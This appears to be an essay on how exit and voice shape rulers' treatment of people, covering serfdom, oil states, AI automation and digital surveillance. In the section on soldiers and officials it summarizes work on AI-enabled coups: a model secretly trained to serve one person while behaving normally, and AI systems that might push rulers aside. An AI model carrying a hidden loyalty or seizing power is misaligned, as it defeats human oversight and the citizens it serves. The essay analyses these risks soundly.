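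By this reasoning, serfdom should have returned to England after the Black Death, as Domar recognized. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained both outcomes with one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). An employer can spend money on force, such as guards or friendly courts, to make leaving worse for a worker. The worker will then accept lower pay. The employer pays only when the harvest succeeds, which happens with a probability *a* that depends on the worker's effort. One more unit of force therefore saves the employer *a* units of pay on average, and the employer keeps adding force until:

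a = χ′(g)

Here *g* is the amount of force and χ′(g) is the cost of one more unit of it. Force is worth more to the employer when the worker puts in more effort. In the basic model, force and effort increase with the gap between the value of a successful harvest and what the worker could get elsewhere.

A plague raises both of these values, so its effect depends on which rises more. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how scarce labor can lead to either outcome.

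| | Value of a successful harvest | What the worker could get elsewhere | Gap | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 | Moderate |
| Afterward, with towns competing for workers | 14 | 12 | 2 | Less |
| Afterward, with few places to go | 14 | 7 | 7 | More |

Towns were generally weaker in eastern Europe, and landlords there had more power to recover runaways. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that peasants' organization mattered more than their chances of escape. Villages in western Germany, for example, had long run many of their own affairs and could resist their lords together, while eastern villages were newer and less united. Western peasants thus had both a better exit and a stronger voice, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

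Later studies show how employers behave when they can use force. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie examined 1757 data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia and found that lords demanded more forced labor where workers were scarcer relative to land. Until 1875, English employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions rose when demand for labor rose, and that wages increased after Parliament repealed the law.

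Landowners who rely on such workers also have reason to oppose democracy. *Landowners and democracy* (Albertus) summarizes the usual explanations. Landowners can't easily shield their land from taxes, and a secret ballot would make it harder to control how their workers vote. The wool merchants in the earlier example could support a parliament more safely because they could move their wealth if the parliament turned against them.

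### Governments that live on oil

Before Kuwait exported oil, its ruling family got much of its income from trade and pearl diving. In 1910 some of the leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler cancelled the taxes and asked them to return. Oil exports began in 1946, and the rulers stopped needing the merchants' money. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the merchants largely gave up their claim to a say in government and received a generous share of the oil wealth instead. They could still have moved to Bahrain, but the ruler would have lost little.

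Michael Ross tested whether this pattern holds generally in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and several other differences. He suggested three explanations. A government with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for a larger army and police force. Finally, oil makes a country rich without creating the factories and skilled jobs that help people organize.

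Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. So they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make countries less democratic, and in some tests it seemed to make them slightly more so.

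Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil in the ground matters less than who gets the money. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments in the developing world nationalized the industry, mostly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil began to hinder democracy only after nationalization. Their reply supports the idea that rulers listen less when they have another source of income, although a theory that works only after 1980 has fewer years of evidence behind it.

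Other researchers addressed the objection by using events or natural conditions that politics didn't control. Kevin Tsui (2011) used the timing of oil discoveries to estimate that a discovery as large as Iraq's leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than its earlier trend predicted. Traviss Cassidy (2019) compared countries with different amounts of the rock formations in which oil can form, and also found that oil harmed democracy. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) agreed that oil helps autocracies survive, but found that it mainly protects them from rival autocrats. This later work mostly supports Ross for the last few decades, but it doesn't establish how much of oil's effect comes from governments needing taxpayers less.

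Even governments rich in oil need their people to stay calm. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and banned demonstrations. Saudis got money because the king feared unrest, but they gained no control over how he spent the rest of the state's money.

A government funded by oil also depends heavily on the few people who produce it. In late 1978 strikes by Iranian oil workers cut output from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The shah was already facing huge demonstrations and left the country in January 1979. Employees of Venezuela's oil company went on strike in December 2002 to force out President Hugo Chávez. He held on for two months, restarted production with the remaining staff and fired about 18,000 people, nearly half the company's workforce. He stayed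 in power until his death in 2013.

Oil didn't make Norway less democratic. When companies found large amounts of it there in 1969, the country's constitution was 155 years old, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Voters and parliament could therefore decide what to do with the money before any politician could use it to escape their control. The government invests the oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent a year. That spending covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and Norwegians pay high taxes to cover most of the rest, so the government still needs them to work.

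Norway was also rich, fairly equal and well run before it found oil, so its experience can't show that elections alone were enough. Venezuela's parties established a democracy in 1958, when the country already lived largely on oil, and kept it going for forty years. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil had helped, because governments could spend on the poor without taxing the rich, who therefore had less reason to support a coup. But oil prices fell in the 1980s, living standards collapsed, and many Venezuelans lost faith in the old parties. In 1998 they elected Chávez, who had led a failed coup six years earlier. When prices rose again, oil revenue helped him win elections while he weakened the courts and the press.

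## What happens to exit and voice when AI can do human work?

A ruler with oil money still needs people to staff the ministries, guard the palace and run the wells. AI that could do nearly all human work, with robots for the physical part, could replace those people. Several writers argued in 2025 that ordinary people would then lose most of their leverage over governments and companies, even if nobody set out to take it from them. They were writing about machines considerably more capable than today's, and they assumed a lot about how rulers would treat people they no longer needed.

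Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems can't run without human work and judgment, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

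If AI can do human work, exit and voice would probably weaken in several parts of the state at once. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. If its police are automated, it needn't worry that officers will refuse to shoot. And if AI systems draft and apply the laws, the law may become too complicated for people to follow, so someone who is refused a disability pension may not know which rule to dispute. All this could happen without an AI rebelling, because companies and governments that insist on using people would be slower and more expensive than their rivals, and would tend to lose to them.

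*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. It argues that powerful organizations care about people who earn them money or could threaten their hold on power. For example, a government that doesn't need educated workers has no financial reason to pay for a school, even though most parents will still want a human teacher for their children.

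In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes and wanted healthy, skilled workers. AI could remove both reasons. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for.

### Strikes

If AI takes today's jobs, people may find new ones. The economist Alex Imas expects them to move into work where customers want a human being, such as therapy, teaching, hospitality and live performance. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti accepts that such jobs might be pleasant and well paid, but says nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. A strike by fitness instructors couldn't stop an economy the way a strike by truck drivers can.

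Borretti raises an objection to his own argument. Rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic. He replies that about 80 percent of France's economy is services, yet strikes in the rest can still paralyze the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of dockers and drivers. He doesn't much like this reply, because it predicts that nothing will change until machines replace the last essential workers, which makes it hard to test in advance.

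Some essential workers have used their leverage while they still have it. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They won a 62 percent pay rise over six years, and a few months later they won a contract that limited automation. They would have had much less leverage if the ports had already automated the cranes.

Carvalho points out that AI companies could gain the kind of power strikers have. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on one company's models, the company could threaten to switch them off. British miners had similar power over the electricity supply in 1974, but thousands of them had to agree to strike. The AI company's threat would be weak if many companies sold equally good AI or if anyone could run it cheaply. Carvalho thought the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025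 made cheap AI more likely. Cheap AI would protect countries from AI companies, but it wouldn't restore workers' leverage, since every employer could afford to replace them.

### Taxes

Rich countries get about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come out of wages. Suppose a government collects $500 billion a year from workers and $100 billion from companies. If automation cuts taxable wages by 60 percent and triples profits, it will collect $200 billion from workers and $300 billion from companies. Its total revenue will fall by a sixth, just as more people need support. A company that pays a tenth of the corporate tax will then be able to take $30 billion with it by leaving, up from $10 billion.

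The company is now in the same position as Bates and Lien's wool merchants. Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with the AI industry, which would pay more tax and gain a say in how governments spend the money.

He also imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family pays tax on the factory's profits, and more tax when it hires a cook or buys clothes. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and kept its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. This danger seems remote, and a government could still tax the land, which the family can't hide.

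The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of *Gradual Disempowerment* but doubts that taxation matters so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he mentions Mitt Romney's remark during the 2012 campaign about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence depends on what they could do if the government mistreated them, such as strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. The research on oil states does not rule out his view.

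### Leaving the country

A government that loses its doctors to emigration has to train new ones or treat the remaining ones better. If AI can do the doctors' work, the government loses little when they leave. It may even save money when people who need support leave. Eritrea, which restricts people of national service age from leaving, would have less reason to do so.

However, Drago and Laine expect fewer chances to immigrate, because countries admit immigrants largely for the economic benefits, which depend on immigrants doing useful work. Some countries would still take in refugees and relatives, and people with money would presumably be welcome almost anywhere. But a Cuban who reached Miami could expect to find a job there, while a future emigrant without savings might have to find a country willing to support them. Governments could then let people leave freely without losing many of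 them.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building. The troops moved slowly and mostly avoided force. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted to end martial law, and Yoon later lost office.

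Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and it would behave normally until the army relied on it. A small group could also gain sole use of models much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. AI systems could replace soldiers and also the civil servants who might leak a plan, resign over it or quietly fail to carry it out.

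A soldier's loyalty can change from one day to the next, depending on whether he has been paid, whether he knows anyone in the crowd and whether he thinks the next unit will obey. A ruler therefore has to keep earning it, and once one unit refuses an order, others learn that they can. A machine's loyalty depends instead on whoever trains it and controls its updates. It has no relatives among the protesters, and rising food prices don't affect it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that leaders with automated forces could rely on a smaller group of supporters and could make the loyalty of AI systems permanent by copying it.

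A machine that can neither leave nor object gives its ruler obedience without the warnings that Hirschman valued in loyal members.

The same uniformity could also protect people. If a thousand soldiers were ordered to arrest parliament, some would obey and others would refuse, but a thousand copies of one AI model would probably all do the same thing. A model trained well to refuse illegal orders could be a more reliable safeguard than the soldiers, but it would be no safeguard if its developers had trained it to obey one man. The protection therefore depends heavily on who decides what the model will refuse and who can check its training.

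*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that automated forces would, for some time, need people to supply and repair them. Those people could refuse to help a ruler. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in a conscript army, so the ruler could choose them carefully and pay them well.

### Bargaining with leaders who need nobody

Gehlbach's model shows what happens to citizens when their leaders depend on them less. In its base case, the citizens' exit value (q_C) is 0.2, their cost of voice (w) is 0.1, and the leaders' payoff without them (q_L) is 0.1.

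Suppose AI can do most of the citizens' work, so q_L rises to 0.7 while everything else stays the same. Organized citizens now get:

x = (1 + 0.2 − 0.7)/2 = 0.25

Organizing would leave them with a net 0.15, less than the 0.2 they would get by staying silent, so they stop organizing. The leaders' share rises from 0.45 to 0.8, even though leaving is as attractive as before and protest is no more dangerous.

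| Case | q_C | q_L | Citizens get if silent | Citizens get if organized, after cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders need the citizens | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Citizens organize |
| AI does most of their work | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Citizens stay silent |
| AI does nearly all of it | 0.2 | 0.9 | No offer | No bargain | Leaders prefer that they go |
| The same, but few countries admit them | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.03 | Citizens stay silent |

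In the third row, q_C and q_L add up to 1.1, which violates Gehlbach's assumption that exit always wastes something. The leaders would have to offer the citizens at least 0.2 to keep them. That would leave the leaders 0.8, but they can get 0.9 alone, so they prefer that the citizens go. In the last row, other countries have become less welcoming, so citizens will stay for 0.05, which the leaders are willing to give.

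The model divides a fixed total of 1, but AI might make a country far richer. Suppose the total rises to 5, and the leaders could get 4.7 of it without the citizens. Organized citizens would still bargain for only 0.25, because they add no more to the total than before. But leaders with 4.7 could give away 1 and hardly miss it. Whether most people became rich or stayed poor would depend on the leaders' generosity, which the model leaves out.

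The model also assumes that citizens leave when talks fail, but people whom nobody needs can stay and cause trouble. Drago and Laine discuss evidence that the threat of such trouble has made some rulers generous. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea reduced infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog made this comparison and found that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

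Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI. He could spot most threats early, put down a revolt with drones, and take back the welfare once the danger had passed. If they are right, AI would raise w as well as q_L.

### People who have votes but no jobs

Retired people have no work to withhold, but politicians are often afraid of them because they can vote. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter fuel payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It did badly in local elections the following May, and in June it restored the payment to about 9 million of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

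The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among people who work. Retirees rely on workers for food and health care however much they have saved, as an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options points out. According to the article, workers treat other generations better because everyone is dependent in childhood and again in old age. A worker who supports pensions is looking after her parents and her own future. The owner of an AI company doesn't have the same self-interest in supporting unemployed clerks, because he doesn't expect to become one.

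Older voters may also be less separate from other voters than the phrase "grey power" suggests. The Political Quarterly reports that 60 percent of Britons over 65 regard the economy as an important problem. Some of older voters' influence therefore probably comes from sharing concerns with people who still work, and not only from outvoting the young.

A vote also matters only if officials and soldiers accept the result. Borretti thinks his fears might not come true, most likely because the people with jobs and guns don't want chaos and so keep the existing system going. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview that a small group with much better AI could gain extreme power without a coup. Checks and balances developed to suit the speed at which people work. If a ministry's AI systems can write thousands of pages of rules in a day, a parliamentary committee will struggle to supervise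 it, and elections could continue but decide less and less.

Even so, it helps to have the vote before governments stop needing people's work. Voters in today's democracies could decide before then what happens to AI profits, much as Norwegians could with oil profits when their country found oil. People in China don't have that opportunity because they can't vote their leaders out.

### Owners, customers and rivals at the top

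Powerful people still need one another even when they don't need anyone else. A president needs the companies that run the data centers, and those companies need chips, electricity and legal protection. Powerful people might keep courts and elections going to protect themselves. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite had favored extending the vote in the nineteenth century without any threat of revolution. With more voters to please, politicians had to spend less on favors for a few and more on things like clean water, which benefited most of the elite too.

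This is an alternative to the view that elites share power only out of fear. But rivals can limit each other's power without including anyone else. England's nobles had a parliament for six centuries before most working men could vote. Carvalho mentions that elites could form a club whose members bargain and trade only among themselves.

People might also keep some leverage as owners of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* because he assumed that people would own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would let their systems act on their own, because those who insisted on approving every decision would fall behind. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new ones. For example, the English aristocracy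 had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

But many of those aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so losing ground to a new elite doesn't have to mean ruin. The greater problem is that most people own very little to begin with. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly 90 percent of the stocks.

Companies also need customers, and people without wages buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why this may not stop companies from replacing their workers. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can save $30,000 a year by replacing a worker. Each replaced worker then spends less, which lowers the companies' combined profit by $40,000, or $400 each. A company that replaces one worker is $29,600 better off from that decision. But if all 100 do it, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000,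 leaving it $10,000 worse off.

Workers can't solve this by bargaining with their own employer, because most of the damage is to other companies. Severance pay would solve it only if it made up for all the lost spending. The companies could agree to automate less, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

In the model, companies that sell to the public have a reason to want the government to support people's incomes. This weakens Carvalho's claim that elites would have no incentive to back a universal basic income. Drago and Laine reply that the economy might come to depend less on ordinary customers. Energy companies, chipmakers and data centers could sell mainly to each other, to governments and to a few very rich people with projects such as settling Mars.

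### The last human jobs

Automation can raise the pay of people who do work that machines can't do. Suppose each patient in a hospital needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing. If AI makes diagnosis almost free, the hospital can afford to treat more patients and will need more nurses. Machines have made human work more valuable in this way many times.

That can stop being true if machines learn the remaining tasks. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse once AI can do nearly everything. In another version, machines quickly take over many tasks but then stop improving at the rest, and wages fall sharply before recovering. Much therefore depends on whether some tasks stay out of machines' reach. Borretti regards that possibility as the second most likely reason he could be wrong.

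Workers can be well paid without having leverage over their government. A country could have millions of well-paid therapists and performers who couldn't stop anything important by striking. A few thousand electricians who kept the data centers running would have far more leverage, because their strike could stop almost everything. Those electricians might become rich, or a ruler might forbid them to quit, as the tsars did with peasants when they were scarce.

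### Where AI differs from oil

In some ways AI could make rulers more independent of their people than oil has. Oil fields run dry, so even Saudi Arabia has reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Drago and Laine point out that AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. It could also replace oil workers, whose strikes helped bring down the shah of Iran.

In other ways the analogy makes the outlook seem too bleak. Governments own much of the world's oil, but AI profits go first to private companies, most of them in a country with elections and courts. The government has to tax those companies like any others. Unlike oil, an AI model can also help a citizen deal with the state, for example by explaining a tax law or drafting an appeal. If good models stay cheap and widely available, AI could help people use their voice better even as it makes their work less necessary.

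AI could also make an autocrat less secure. Medieval Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys from distant lands and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, partly because the boys had no family ties in Egypt. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan, then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. An autocrat with an AI army would depend on the engineers who trained it, and perhaps on a foreign supplier. He couldn't be sure that nobody had made it secretly loyal to someone else. Borretti expects that the AI systems themselves would eventually push such rulers aside.

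None of this would necessarily help the people he rules. The mamluks replaced one sultan with another, and ordinary Egyptians had no more say than before. But a ruler who fears his machines may prefer to keep some human soldiers and officials, who could still refuse his orders.

### How far has this gone?

AI's abilities are growing fast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers. A model that can do 27-hour tasks can't necessarily do a programmer's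 job, which also involves meetings, unclear instructions and responsibility for mistakes.

Employment has changed much more slowly, even in call centers, where answering customers is an obvious job for a chatbot. The data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centers worldwide employed only 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

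Young workers may be feeling the effects first. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring juniors before they fired anyone, since that saves money without the trouble of layoffs. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones. Their older colleagues had kept their jobs. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark through 2024. Both studies predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

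In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received 53.8 percent of what businesses outside farming produced, the smallest share since records began in 1947. AI can't explain most of the decline, because the share had already fallen from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016. Unemployment in the United States stayed below 5 percent throughout 2025.

People can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, notes that workers' economic power shifts when an algorithm monitors them or when employers compare the price of their work with a machine's. A translator whose client can get a decent AI draft for free may have to accept half her old fee. She would still count as employed, so unemployment figures would not show her loss.

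The quit rate is a better sign of whether workers think they can find another job. About 3 percent of American employees quit each month in early 2022, compared with about 2 percent in late 2025. Most of that drop came as the hiring boom after the pandemic faded, so it isn't good evidence about AI either. The dockworkers' victory in 2024 shows that some workers could still shut down important operations.

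Workers who expect AI to replace them may turn to voting. *What is Work For?* (2026) analyzed a survey of more than 5,000 workers in four countries. Among those who valued their work mainly for community or status, the more likely people thought AI was to take their job, the more they supported redistribution. The relationship was weak, and the survey can't show that fear of AI caused it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's gets about 75 percent. If AI companies begin to provide shares as large as these oil shares, governments will depend much less on what their people earn.

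## What does pervasive monitoring do to leaving and speaking up?

In the 1980s about one East German in a hundred secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues for the Stasi, the secret police. Few governments could afford to watch people so closely. Cameras, phones and AI now let a government follow far more people with far fewer staff, which makes both speaking up and leaving riskier.

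Suppose a nurse wants to organize a march against hospital closures. If the police can read her messages, they can detain her before she sets a date instead of having to arrest thousands of marchers later. Her colleagues may avoid the subject because one of them could be an informer. If she decides to emigrate instead, an officer at the airport may find her name on a list. If she gets out and keeps criticizing the government, the police can visit her parents.

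### Informers and trust

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the lasting effects of the Stasi's informers. They compared counties on opposite sides of district borders, because the Stasi's district offices decided how closely to watch their own territory, while the central government decided nearly everything else. They used only the differences in informer numbers that came from how each district ran its surveillance. The Stasi may also have recruited more informers where people were already hostile, which would distort a simple comparison of places with many and few informers.

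After reunification, people from East German counties that the Stasi had watched closely trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. In the 2019 version of the study, raising the number of informers by a little over a third of the average lowered income by €84 a month and had a small effect on trust, lowering it by a tenth of a standard deviation.

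Digital monitoring may damage trust less than in-person surveillance does, because it doesn't require friends to betray each other. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) tested this in an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged students from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in other people or their belief that the regime was legitimate. If this holds outside universities, a ruler can now deter people as the Stasi did while doing less to turn them against each other or the state.

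This advantage may depend on people not thinking much about the monitoring. *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025) reports on a survey experiment and interviews with 50 people in China. Support for digital control fell considerably among people who received revealing information about it, especially if they felt it was aimed at them personally. The deterrent effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but less so once they get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking them.

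### Arrests instead of welfare

A ruler who doesn't know who his opponents are may have to keep everyone reasonably content. Xu (2020) argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that better information lets him arrest a few people instead. Suppose a county has 100,000 residents, 50 of whom would organize protests if they could. The ruler can spend an extra $20 a year on each resident's welfare, or $2 million in total, so that the 50 find few followers. If monitoring tells him who they are, he can jail them at a cost of $10,000 each, or $500,000 in total.

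Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population records to identity checks at hotels and stations and to internet monitoring. County governments in places that completed it earlier increased spending on the police and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than governments elsewhere did. A later phase added street cameras, and counties that got them first arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled.

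Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that had completed the first phase. The shortfall was larger than the extra spending on security, so a tight budget can't fully explain it. The arrest records are incomplete, however. By 2017, counties with and without the early cameras had similar numbers of arrests, and Xu suggested that the police might have run out of activists to arrest or that people had learned to hide.

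### Facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition software. Police bought more of it in the three months after unrest. That made it hard to tell whether the software worked, since the places that bought the most already had the most unrest.

To get around this, the economists used weather that makes protest more likely, and checked whether it had less effect where the police already owned more of the software. The effect was about a quarter smaller where the police owned one standard deviation more, and about half as large where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no such difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect governments that like new technology.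 But the police didn't buy the software at random, so something else about these places could still have affected the result.

Chinese police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers who might refuse a ruler's orders. The companies that sold the software became about three times as likely to start exporting, so police in other countries may benefit from China's spending.

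*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, found a similar pattern. It used AI to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 meters, and some protesters may have just moved down the street. The city comparison shows only a correlation, but together the two studies suggest that the police gain much more from knowing who people are than from filming them.

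### Which posts disappear

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in early 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors removed about 13 percent overall. When a topic suddenly attracted many posts, the share removed rose by 27 percentage points on average if the topic involved protest or other collective action, but fell slightly if it was a government policy or ordinary news.

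Censors were no more likely to remove a post if it criticized the government, even harshly. They did remove posts about collective action, including ones that supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in one province rushed to buy iodized salt because of a false rumor that it protects against radiation. Censors removed many posts about the rumor, although it had nothing to do with politics. They seem to have tolerated individual complaints while making it harder for people to act together.

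Critics in China probably have less freedom now. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how the government tightened censorship after Xi came to power in late 2012. Censorship also needs less labor than it did in 2011, when a single website might employ up to 1,000 people to read posts. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples that seemed designed to help a language model flag sensitive posts. Its high-priority topics included pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labor disputes, which can all lead to street protests. A language model can also recognize sarcasm and veiled references that a list of banned words would miss.

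### Travel and exile

Governments can use travel records to control voice as well as exit. Xu writes that the Golden Shield system alerts the local police when a known petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, so they can stop the trip. In June 2022 people who couldn't withdraw their savings from several banks in Henan province planned to protest in its capital, Zhengzhou. Officials there changed the Covid health codes on 1,317 people's phones to red, which barred them from trains and public places. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

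In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request does not show that the system exists.

Exit bans can also affect people who settled abroad long ago. In July 2025 China stopped Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker based in Atlanta, from leaving after a visit, and said she was involved in a criminal case. Freedom House, an American organization that tracks political rights, reported in 2024 that over the previous decade at least 55 governments had restricted the movement of people they saw as threats.

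Leaving doesn't always put people beyond a government's reach. Freedom House counted 1,219 physical incidents of transnational repression by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including killings, kidnappings and unlawful deportations of exiles. The count excludes threats and hacking, which are cheaper and probably much more common. In March 2025, for example, exiled leaders of the World Uyghur Congress received emails with a link to a Uyghur text editor that someone had altered to spy on them.

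A government can also punish relatives who stayed behind. In 2025 the Hong Kong police charged the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in the United States, with trying to handle money from her insurance policy. Such cases make leaving less attractive to anyone who hopes to speak freely abroad. They also deprive people at home of what exiles might have told them. In Moldova, what people abroad told those at home helped change an election.

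### Monitoring at work

Employers use similar tools. In a survey the OECD published in 2025, 90 percent of American managers said their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 percent across the four European countries covered and was 40 percent in Japan. Capasso notes that apps and wearable devices can track workers after hours and record how they sleep.

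Some employers have used data to look for workers who might organize. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the Amazon-owned grocery chain, scored its stores on their risk of unionizing, using measures such as staff turnover and distance from a union office. Managers can use such scores to decide which stores to watch, though the scores don't identify individual organizers. A store manager who also has records of who talks to whom could probably find the organizers before they had enough signatures for a union vote.

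In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it slightly increased stress. Employers may still value it for other reasons, such as preventing theft or accidents.

### Monitoring and automation together

In Gehlbach's base case, raising the cost of voice (w) from 0.1 to 0.4 silences citizens and leaves their leaders with 0.8. Monitoring is a cheap way to raise that cost.

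Leaders may also be tempted to close the border. Suppose this reduces the citizens' exit value (q_C) from 0.2 to 0. Silent citizens now get nothing, while organized citizens bargain for:

x = (1 + 0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45

They keep only 0.05 after the cost of 0.4, but that is better than nothing, so they organize. The leaders' share drops from 0.8 to 0.55. So a ruler who watches his people closely but still needs them does better to leave the border open.

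If AI can do most of the citizens' work, the leaders' payoff without them (q_L) rises to 0.7, and this result changes. In every row of this table, the border is closed and citizens get 0 if they stay silent.

| Case | w | q_L | Citizens get if organized, after cost | What they do | Leaders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Organize | 0.55 |
| Monitoring only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Organize | 0.55 |
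| Automation only | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | Organize | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.25 | Stay silent | 1.00 |

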